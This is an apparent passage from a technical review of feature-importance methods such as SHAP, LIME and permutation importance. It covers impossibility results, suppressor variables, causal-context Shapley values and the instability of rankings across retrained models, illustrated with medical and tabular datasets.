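The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around the case, with some baseline cases outside the interval of interest. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the case and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

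The proof uses completeness, which ties the score to the average output over the baseline cases, so changing the model far from the case changes the score without affecting the model's behaviour nearby. For example, lowering model A's output at 0 from 0 to −4 raises its score from 1 to 5 but leaves the model flat around 1. Linearity extends this to many features, because the scores of an additive model can be adjusted one at a time. So for any two kinds of local behaviour, there are two models, one with each, that have the same score. A reader using the score must therefore reject the null hypothesis with the same probability *p* for both.

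The failure also occurs outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues considered simple one-feature curves, *ax<sup>n</sup>* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the curves.

### Experiments on eight datasets

Ordinary training might still produce networks for which the scores are informative. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (on wine, credit approval, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and the age of abalone) and three of images. Average test accuracy was between 80 and 100 per cent on seven of the datasets. The eighth, on abalone, involved predicting a number rather than a class.

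For each network, they took 20 test cases and made 20 copies of each case for every feature they examined. The copies varied that feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and left the others alone. The network's outputs for the copies gave the true answers to two questions:

- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does?
- Does the output vary more than it does for 80 per cent of features?

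The researchers then tried to answer both questions from the importance scores, using 40 cut-offs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Guessing could be right more than half the time when one answer was much more common than the other, but Bilodeau and colleagues report that answers based on the scores were still no more accurate than guessing. Integrated Gradients generally worked worse with a baseline that set all features to zero than with one that set them to their minimum values.

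Three simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data: the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. The gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes because it measures exactly how the output responds to them. But on the images, none of the methods did much better than guessing.

### Querying the classifier directly

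The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues suggest is to change the feature and see what the classifier does. How many queries this takes depends on how abruptly the output can change. If it changes by at most *L* for each unit of the feature, then *n* random queries within a distance *δ* detect a response of size *ε* with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Suppose that the slope of the output is never steeper than *L* = 1, and an analyst wants to detect a bump of height 0.01 when the feature increases by up to 0.05. The bump must be at least 0.02 wide, which is 40 per cent of the interval. Each random query therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of landing on it. Five queries find it with a probability of at least 92 per cent, and they never cause a false alarm if the classifier is flat.

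The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. SHAP can take more than that. Their own SHAP calculations for tables combined 500 samples of feature subsets with 100 background cases, or up to 50,000 evaluations for each case. With the queries, however, the analyst has to decide in advance which change to look for.

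### From single cases to rankings

The theorem does not apply to linear models, where dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the slope exactly. It also describes the worst case over a large class of models, so it does not show that any particular classifier's scores are wrong. Most importantly for a comparison with experts, it concerns behaviour near a single case, whereas published rankings usually average absolute SHAP values over a dataset.

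Averaging solves the problem in the one-feature example. If the dataset has eleven cases, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, model C's mean absolute score is about 0.17 and model D's is still 0. With a single feature, this mean is zero only if the model's output is the same for every case in the data.

This guarantee does not hold when features interact. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a two-feature model whose data points all lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of 0 at every data point, although the model's output depends on it.

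A smaller example works in the same way. Suppose that a dataset contains four kinds of case in equal numbers, with the feature values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For all of them, the model's output equals the first feature. For combinations in which both features differ from zero, which never occur in the data, the output is −3 times the first feature. The SHAP values for the case (1, 0) are as follows:

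| Order | Contribution of first feature | Contribution of second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First feature, then second | −1 | 2 |
| Second feature, then first | 1 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | 1 |

When only the first feature is known, the software fills in the second from other cases. Half of these combinations are impossible and have an output of −3, which lowers the average to −1. Over the whole dataset, the first feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0 and the second has 0.5, so the second feature ranks higher even though the output equals the first feature in every real case.

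Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest shuffling every column of the data independently before computing the scores, so that the average includes the impossible combinations. In the small example, both features then score 0.5. They prove that a feature with a small enough score on the shuffled data is safe to discard. If the classifier has *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the feature's score is at most *ε*, then some function without that feature differs from the classifier by a mean squared error of less than *d*²*ε* on the shuffled data. With ten features, a score of 0.0001 gives a limit of 0.01, but with 100 features the same limit requires a score of 0.000001. The guarantee does not cover the high scores on which a match with experts depends.

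Both examples rely on functions designed to produce misleading SHAP values, and averaging may do less harm in practice. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this by switching off features inside a language model in 100 sentences. SHAP values for the individual sentence predicted the direction of the effect better than averaged values did. They also seemed better at identifying the most important features, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison was limited to features active in the sentence.

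### Impossible combinations of features

Permutation importance also evaluates the classifier on cases that cannot exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy among the patients creates pregnant men, and the score depends partly on what the model predicts for them. These predictions are extrapolations because the training data contains no such patients.

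Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on data generated from a known formula with ten features. The first five had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the rest had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and repeated the simulation 50 times. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and neural networks ranked them above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking for the linear models was still correct.

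A second simulation shows how this happens. The target depended only on the first of two correlated features, and a forest learned this well where there were data. Shuffling the second feature created combinations far from the data. For these, each tree predicted from a group of training cases that might resemble the altered case in only one feature. The forest's output therefore varied with the irrelevant feature too, which increased the error. The score correctly measured how the forest behaves on such combinations, but they would never occur in use.

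*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in real data, using 506 records of Boston house prices with 13 features. The paper's most accurate model, a linear regression with added terms for pairs of features, explained about 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. Under ordinary shuffling, its most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. When shuffling was restricted to values that fit the other features, that score fell to about 0.72, and highway access and the property tax rate ranked highest.

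SHAP had the same problem. In thousands of dollars, one house was worth 8.8 and the model valued it at 6.0, but the tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation had included houses that could not exist, and the model predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of them. The random forest's scores, by contrast, changed little under restricted shuffling. The neural network's top features stayed the same, although ordinary shuffling had inflated some of their scores severalfold.

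The size of the error therefore depends on the model and on how closely the features are related. Medical data often have closely related features. In the electrocardiogram study of left ventricular hypertrophy, for example, the classifiers used hundreds of measurements of the same heartbeats, and shuffling values among patients could easily produce combinations that no real heartbeat would have. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the model's predictions before and after shuffling to look for values far outside the normal range.

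Hooker and Mentch recommend restricted shuffling, or training a new model after removing or shuffling the feature. When they used retraining to rank 14 features that predict hourly bicycle rentals, temperature went from important to quite unimportant. It may have dropped partly because retraining measures something different, namely whether other features can replace temperature. Similarly, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that restricted shuffling can greatly underestimate the importance of highly correlated features.

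### Manipulated explanations

Someone who wants to hide what a classifier relies on can exploit these weaknesses. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal defendants, crime rates and loans to build classifiers that decided by race or gender alone, then disguised them. When the disguise used one harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first in 91 to 100 per cent of test cases, and the predictions did not change. SHAP was harder to fool: race or gender lost first place in 67 to 100 per cent of cases, and 75 to 91 per cent of the predictions stayed the same.

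This kind of disguise takes deliberate effort, so it gives no reason to suspect the rankings that medical researchers publish about their own models. But when a supplier wants a regulator or a hospital to approve its classifier, a ranking that experts like is weak evidence, because the supplier may have arranged it.

### Replies in defence of the methods

Defenders of SHAP point to the properties that make it unique. One of these is completeness, which Bilodeau and colleagues blame for part of the failure. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* describes completeness as useful because it keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the model's output. Haufe and colleagues reply that such axioms are meaningful sanity checks but do not define what a correct explanation is.

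Another defence is that critics and users are asking different questions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares interventional SHAP, which fills in unknown features with values from any other cases, with observational SHAP, which uses values that fit the known features. The paper argues that the right choice depends on the application. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), interventional SHAP is "true to the model" because it gives credit only to features that the model uses.

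Interventional SHAP has an advantage for finding out what a classifier relies on. If two features always have the same value and the classifier uses only one of them, interventional SHAP gives that feature all the credit, while observational SHAP divides it equally between the two. But interventional SHAP also counts uses that occur only in impossible combinations of feature values, as in the four-case example. The classifier may also use a feature that isn't informative, such as a suppressor variable, which only cancels noise in another feature. The impossibility theorem covers interventional SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for observational SHAP.

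Other researchers accept the criticism and change the method. *VARSHAP* (2025) cites the theorem as a formal statement of SHAP's dependence on distant parts of the model, and proposes a local score based on variance instead. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* replaces the rule that assigns a value to each subset of features, and maintains that the corrected scores are safe to use. But Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

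*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them rest on assumptions. It says applied papers should state the baseline and the rule for unknown features, because without them the reported score is "an underdetermined quantity". In the four-case example, changing the rule reverses the ranking. Interventional SHAP gives the first feature 0 and the second 0.5, while observational SHAP gives the first 0.5 and the second 0. An expert list that named only the first feature would match the observational ranking and contradict the interventional one, although both describe the same classifier on the same data.

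## Features that rank high without being informative

The argument's second premise is that a high-ranking feature is informative about the target. This can be false even when the ranking is faithful, because an accurate classifier may need a feature unrelated to the target.

### Correcting blood pressure for age

Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. For example, the disease might be equally common at every age and raise systolic blood pressure by 20 points, while healthy people average 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70. A reading of 135 would suggest the disease in a 30-year-old but be normal for a 70-year-old. Age alone does not help identify who is ill, but a classifier given a patient's age can subtract the normal blood pressure for that age and use the remainder to detect the disease.

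Age is a suppressor variable in this case, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Lighting and weather can also be suppressors in photographs. When two patients have the same reading, the classifier gives the older one a lower risk, so a plot of SHAP values could wrongly suggest that age protects against the disease.

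### Two examples with known answers

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues introduced two small examples of suppression in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Brain researchers often read a model's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know whether a region with a high weight is involved in that processing.

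In the simpler example, which Haufe and colleagues call Example B, the first feature is the target minus the second feature, and the second feature is independent of the target:

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

The best linear model adds the two features, each with a weight of 1, and recovers the target exactly. Suppose that *Y* and *X*<sub>2</sub> are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. There are four equally common cases, shown here with their interventional SHAP values:

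| Target *Y* | *X*<sub>2</sub> | *X*<sub>1</sub> | Model output | SHAP value of *X*<sub>1</sub> | SHAP value of *X*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three measures give *X*<sub>2</sub> some importance, although it is uninformative, with a value of 1 in exactly half the cases of each class. The mean absolute SHAP value is 1 for both features, so they tie for first place, and in the first and last cases *X*<sub>2</sub> gets all the credit. Observational SHAP gives averages of 0.75 for *X*<sub>1</sub> and 0.25 for *X*<sub>2</sub>. Shuffling *X*<sub>1</sub> lowers the accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, and shuffling *X*<sub>2</sub> lowers it to 75 per cent.

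Example A adds noise that the model cannot remove completely. The target *Y* is again 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the target plus noise, and the second is noise alone. The two noise terms have standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> and a correlation of *c*. If *c* is not zero, the second feature reveals something about the noise in the first, and the best linear classifier uses it to correct the first. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give its weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1:

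$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\, s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, *c s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub> is about 1.01. The weights are therefore about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature has the larger weight in absolute value. This second feature alone classifies cases no better than chance, but adding it to the first raises accuracy from 87 to 97 per cent.

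Raw weights depend on the units of measurement, so analysts usually scale them by each feature's spread. This puts the informative feature ahead, but the other still gets about half its score:

| Score | *X*<sub>1</sub> (informative) | *X*<sub>2</sub> (uninformative) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Weight times standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value (interventional) | 0.79 | 0.40 |
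| Loss of accuracy after shuffling | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 0.91 | 0 |

In this two-feature example, the suppressor always has the lower scaled score, because the ratio of its score to the other is *c s*<sub>1</sub>/√(1 + *s*<sub>1</sub>²), which is below 1. With more features, a suppressor can rank first. Suppose ten measurements each equal the target plus a shared baseline plus their own noise, and an eleventh feature records the baseline. The best linear classifier gives each measurement the same weight and gives the baseline −10 times that weight. If the baseline and the separate noise terms each have a variance of 1, the baseline's scaled score is almost six times that of any measurement.

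### The statistical association property

Wilming and colleagues turn the second premise into a requirement that a method can pass or fail. Haufe and colleagues call it the statistical association property. A method has the property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here *e<sub>j</sub>* is the score of feature *j*, and ⊥̸ means "is not independent of". The converse is not required, so a method may ignore informative features that the classifier doesn't use.

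Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that popular methods produce in Example A. Together with earlier results by other researchers, their formulas show that the following methods lack the property:

- permutation importance
- SHAP, in both its interventional and observational versions
- LIME
- gradients and Integrated Gradients
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature
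- counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision
- layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which trace a neural network's output back through its layers.

Pixel flipping, a common test of whether an explanation is faithful, has the same weakness. It removes a feature and checks whether the predictions get worse. Removing the suppressor makes them worse, so an explanation that highlights the suppressor passes the test.

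A few methods gave the uninformative feature a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between a feature and the model's output, as in the last row of the table above. The output contains the noise of *X*<sub>1</sub>, which varies with *X*<sub>2</sub>, and a negative multiple of *X*<sub>2</sub>. Their contributions to the output's covariance with *X*<sub>2</sub> cancel. The methods that succeed all use the correlations in the training data, whereas most of the others use only the model. Uninformative features can rank high even in simple models, since the best classifier in Example A is a linear formula with two weights. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) is one of several attempts to extend the idea behind Pattern beyond linear models.

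### Correct classifiers that experts would reject

A correct classifier may rank features highly that no expert would name. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed that experts could judge a model by comparing its LIME explanations with their own knowledge, but Haufe and colleagues conclude that such comparisons cannot straightforwardly confirm or reject a model. For example, a doctor who knows that age is unrelated to a disease may discard the classifier that makes the best use of blood pressure because it uses age to adjust the readings.

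In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues showed the effect in images. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, in two classes. The classes differed only in the upper left and lower left corners. A strong disturbance, unrelated to the class, covered the upper left and upper right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Yet in one dataset that the researchers plotted, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation scored the uninformative upper right corner well above the informative lower left one.

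Across all the datasets, methods were compared by how often they scored a random informative pixel above a random uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The medians for LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while Pattern's came close to 1. In images, visually striking regions also tend to get high scores. According to Haufe and colleagues, *Feature salience* (2026) found this whether the regions were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data.

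Suppression can also produce a match for the wrong reason. Age is a risk factor for so many diseases that few doctors would be surprised to see it ranked near the top. It came third in the electrocardiogram study of left ventricular hypertrophy. If normal values of the other measurements shift with age, the classifier may have used age to correct them, to estimate how common the condition is, or both. Its high rank matches what cardiologists know in each case.

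### The objection that the classifier really uses the feature

A defender of the scores can reply that they describe the model accurately. The classifier in Example A uses the second feature, and its accuracy would fall by ten percentage points without it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a consensus that importance should at least be related to predictive power, and links importance to whether a feature still depends on the target once the other features are known. By that standard, a suppressor is important. For the doctor in Ewald and colleagues' example, it is a biomarker that has no association with the disease but is still worth measuring.

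Haufe and colleagues answer that it is unclear what "using a feature" means. In Example B, the output always equals the target, so it is independent of *X*<sub>2</sub>. If *X*<sub>2</sub> rises by 1 in the real world, *X*<sub>1</sub> falls by 1 and the output stays the same. The output changes only if an analyst alters *X*<sub>2</sub> in the data and leaves *X*<sub>1</sub> alone, as permutation importance and interventional SHAP do. This ambiguity matters in practice when the feature is sex or race. A hiring model with a non-zero weight for sex may be favouring one sex, or it may be removing a difference between the sexes from another measurement so that its decisions do not depend on sex.

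A high permutation importance on test data shows that the classifier would predict less well without the feature's true values. It doesn't show that the feature is related to the target, or in which direction. Whether such a feature matches expert knowledge depends on how the researchers compiled the expert list. Suppose age is unrelated to a disease but helps the classifier interpret blood pressure. Age would belong on a list of what doctors look at, because they also judge blood pressure against what is normal for a patient's age, but not on a textbook's list of risk factors.

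An analyst can check whether each top-ranked feature is associated with the target in the data. In Example A, this check would immediately show that the second feature is not. But some features are informative only in combination, such as distance and patient type in the simplified welfare rule. Under the association property, neither would count as important. Martin and Haufe (2026) make the same point in *cc-Shapley* with a target that is the product of two independent features. Their example works if each feature is 1 or −1.

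Like a suppressor, each of those two features is independent of the target on its own but depends on it once the other feature is known. The causal relationships are different, though. Distance and patient type determine eligibility, whereas age and the disease both affect blood pressure and have no effect on each other.

### Adding causal context to Shapley values

Martin and Haufe therefore build causal knowledge into the score. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

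$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where *C* is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, *Y* is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and *U* is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99 per cent after 20 grams of carbohydrate, 21 per cent after 60 grams and less than 0.1 per cent after 100 grams. A big breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. Ordinary Shapley values consequently count carbohydrate as evidence against diabetes, as if a single large breakfast protected people from the disease.

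A variable with two causes, such as the glucose reading, is called a collider. Its causes may be unrelated in general, but they become related among cases with the same reading. The Shapley formula creates this relation whenever it measures what carbohydrate adds to a known glucose reading:

$$I_S(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, S] - E[Y \mid S]$$

Martin and Haufe call the known features *S* the context. They replace the observed context with one that somebody has set from outside, written do(*S*):

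$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

If somebody writes "130" on the form without measuring it, the number carries no information about the patient's health, and knowing about the breakfast doesn't help interpret it. The probability of diabetes stays at 15 per cent whatever the patient ate, so carbohydrate scores zero. Glucose still gets credit, including for being more informative once the doctor knows about the breakfast. Averaging these differences in probability with the usual Shapley weights gives the causal-context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley value.

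Martin and Haufe prove that the new score has the association property if the causal diagram contains no open path between the uninformative feature and the target. Setting the other features from outside cannot open such a path. The score also gives importance to features that are informative only in combination, which a check of one feature at a time would miss.

The correction also matters for informative features. In a second simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high index look like evidence against diabetes, and the cc-Shapley values reversed the sign. Another test used real data on eight proteins, and the task was to predict the level of one of them. For two of the other proteins, the ordinary values partly had the opposite direction to the protein's simple association with the target. The cc-Shapley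 values were closer to that association.

The method requires a causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and drawing one usually takes expert knowledge. An algorithm can sometimes recover the diagram from data, as it did for 3,000 simulated linear systems, but only under special assumptions about the noise. The calculation also requires fitting two models for each feature in each context, and with 20 features, each feature has 524,288 contexts.

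Comparing cc-Shapley rankings with expert knowledge raises two further difficulties. The formula uses the target *Y* where SHAP uses the classifier's output, so a cc-Shapley ranking describes which features are informative, not what a particular classifier has learned. If experts drew the diagram, some of the agreement between the ranking and the experts also comes from the diagram.

### Scores read as facts about the data

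Many researchers move from claims about a model to claims about the world without noticing. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME to interpret a model. Of these, 97.8 per cent used the scores to compare how strongly features matter, and 75.4 per cent used them to infer the direction of a feature's effect.

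Feature-importance scores can support legitimate statements about a model's predictions, but 42.5 per cent of the studies reviewed presented such statements as facts about the real outcome. Some, for example, treated SHAP values as evidence of which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 studies in leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the rest. Human coders and a language model classified the studies separately, and the researchers re-examined the disagreements. They counted a study only if it also drew practical recommendations from the scores and never limited its claims to the model. But they stopped their general search after finding 150 suitable papers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

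### Simulations with a known formula

To find out how often this reading goes wrong, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases from known formulas. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features and differed in how many squared terms and interactions the formula contained and in how strongly one pair of features was correlated. For each dataset, the researchers trained several kinds of model, chose the most accurate and compared its scores with the formula in two ways:

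- **Direction.** They shifted one feature of a case and checked whether its score and the true outcome moved the same way. The measure is the share of shifts for which they did, with a separate rule for shifts that barely affect the outcome.
- **Strength.** They ranked the features by mean absolute score, once for the trained model and once for the true formula, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With five features, exchanging the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth gives 0.5.

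On average, both methods did well, and SHAP did better than LIME. But results varied widely between datasets, and in the worst cases the strength measure for SHAP and the direction measure for LIME fell to about 0.5, which is close to what guessing would achieve. A researcher with real data has no formula to compare with, and so cannot tell directly whether either method works well on that dataset.

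Among models with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, SHAP's direction measure rose by about 0.10 for each additional five points of accuracy, but some of the most accurate models still had misleading scores. Wang and colleagues identify correlation between features as the main cause, because a model can then replace one feature with another with little loss of accuracy. Their design exaggerates this problem somewhat. At the highest of the three levels of correlation, the two features are identical, so how the formula divides the weight between them cannot be determined from any amount of data. On the other hand, each dataset had only one correlated pair, far fewer than most medical records contain.

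The researchers then looked for a warning sign that doesn't require the formula. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, whose accuracies lay within three percentage points of one another, and measured how similar their SHAP rankings were. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature came first for one model and eleventh for another. The table shows how closely agreement among such near-equal models was correlated with the two measures of correctness across the datasets:

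| Agreement among models | SHAP direction | SHAP strength | LIME direction | LIME strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their feature rankings | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| In their predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Disagreement between the rankings is therefore a useful sign that a ranking does not reflect the true formula, though it is much less informative about the direction of effects. Agreement between the predictions is almost no guide to whether the ranking is right. Averaging the scores over the ten models did not remove the failures, and the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether averaging improved SHAP's direction measure. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to select features and then estimated their effects with a causal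 inference method.

Agreement among models would not reveal a suppressor, however. In the simulations, the features determine the outcome, and a ranking counts as correct if it matches SHAP scores for the true formula. A suppressor misleads differently, because using it improves the classifier's predictions. Example A has only one best linear classifier, so well-trained linear models will all give the uninformative feature a large weight, and their rankings will agree. Haufe and colleagues warn that this consistency may convince people that the feature carries essential information about the target.

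## Correlated features and rankings that change on retraining

The argument's third premise is that another training run would rank much the same features at the top. This is least certain when two features carry nearly the same information, because a classifier can then use either one with almost no loss of accuracy. Medical data often contain such features. The Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, a standard test case, describes each of 569 tissue samples with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The measurements include radius, perimeter and area, and 21 pairs have correlations above 0.9.

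In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) repeated a common procedure 50 times on these data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Each time, they trained 30 models, kept the best one and ranked its features by average SHAP value. The Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings averaged 0.376, where 1 means identical rankings.

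### How boosting comes to favour one feature

These models used gradient boosting, which builds a classifier from a long sequence of small decision trees. The algorithm fits each new tree to the residuals, the errors left by the earlier trees. Suppose that perimeter and area predict cancer about equally well. A tiny difference in the random sample of cases may decide which one the first tree uses first. If it uses perimeter, it removes part of the signal that the two features share, so both become less useful to the next tree, but perimeter keeps a slight lead. Over hundreds of trees the lead grows, and perimeter ends up with most of the importance. With another random seed, the first tree may use area first, and area may end up with most of the importance instead.

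Caraker and colleagues call this first-mover bias. Their algebra supports only part of the account. They consider boosting with straight lines instead of trees, for a target that depends only on feature A. After one step, A is 1/*ρ*² times as useful as feature B for the next step, where *ρ* is their correlation. At *ρ* = 0.9, that is about 1.23 times. But A had the same advantage before the first step, so its lead has not grown. They acknowledge that when A and B contribute equally, straight-line boosting alternates between them. They attribute the growing lead in real trees to the trees' thresholds and depth, and to the random subset of features that each tree may use.

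In simulated data with groups of five equally important features, correlated at 0.9, the top feature's share of its group's importance rose steadily as a single model gained trees. Averaging separately trained models with the same total number of trees kept the share flat. Rankings were least consistent for a single model with about 15,000 trees, with an average correlation of 0.938 between repetitions, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model and 0.977 for averages over many models.

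### Three requirements that conflict

The impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues applies to any kind of model and any importance score. It concerns three properties of a ranking:

- A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- A complete ranking decides the order of every pair of features. (The completeness of SHAP values is a different property, which concerns their sum.)

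The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put either perimeter or area first, say perimeter. If the ranking is also stable, it puts perimeter first for every model, including one that scores area higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

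The proof is short and depends mostly on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues derive from symmetry. If perimeter and area play exactly the same role in the data, any model that favours perimeter has an equally accurate counterpart that favours area. A random training procedure with no built-in preference is equally likely to produce either model, so any fixed order is wrong for half the models. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, but both orders can still occur if the difference between the features is small compared with the randomness of training.

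Some training procedures involve no randomness. When XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, uses every case and every feature for each tree, the random seed has no effect, and 50 runs gave identical rankings. The rankings varied again when the researchers trained each model on a different 80 per cent of the cases.

For gradient boosting, the paper also predicts how unequal the two scores will be:

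$$\frac{\text{score of the favoured feature}}{\text{score of the other feature}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

This formula also assumes that the score is proportional to the number of times the trees test a feature, and that each test uses up all the signal the two features share. At *ρ* = 0.9, the favoured feature should get about 84 of every 100 tests and the other 16, a ratio of 5.3. Caraker and colleagues measured ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5 at this correlation, depending on the depth of the trees. One reason is that a single test divides the cases into two groups, so it captures at most 64 per cent of the variation in a normally distributed feature. The researchers treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and the theorem does not depend on it.

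Random forests grow each tree independently, so an early choice doesn't affect later trees. Over many trees, two equivalent features get about the same number of tests, and the ratio approaches 1. This makes the scores fairer, but features with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks on retraining. In the simulations at *ρ* = 0.9, whole rankings from random forests were as reproducible as those from averaged boosted models, but agreement on the top five features was 0.375 for the forests and 0.863 for the averaged models.

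### Flip rates in real data

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer data to measure how unstable the order of individual feature pairs is. A pair's flip rate is roughly how often its order reverses from one model to another. The maximum rate is 50 per cent, at which the order is as unpredictable as a coin toss. In the table, "worst" refers to the largest values in a sample.

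| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Of all 435 pairs, 37 per cent had a flip rate above 10 per cent. Some of this came from giving each model a different split into training and test data; the share fell to 23 per cent when the split was fixed. Neural networks were even less stable, with 87 per cent of pairs above the threshold. Part of that could have been sampling noise in the SHAP calculation, so the researchers recalculated the SHAP values of one unchanged network 20 times. Only 11 per cent of pairs then crossed the threshold, which means most of the instability came from training.

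Features change places in a ranking when they are both highly correlated and similarly important, so high correlation alone is not enough. In a set of 32,581 real loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and the two never changed places.

The researchers then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 52 of them (68 per cent), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10 per cent. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest, which have more pairs that could flip. The paper's introduction describes the 68 per cent as datasets in which the most important feature changes, but the survey counted flips anywhere in the ranking, even near the bottom. It therefore shows that some instability is common,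 but not that two thirds of published rankings have the wrong feature at the top.

### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train at least 25 models, average each feature's score over them, and report a tie when the data do not settle the order. This gives up completeness to gain stability. To decide on a tie, the analyst calculates

$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

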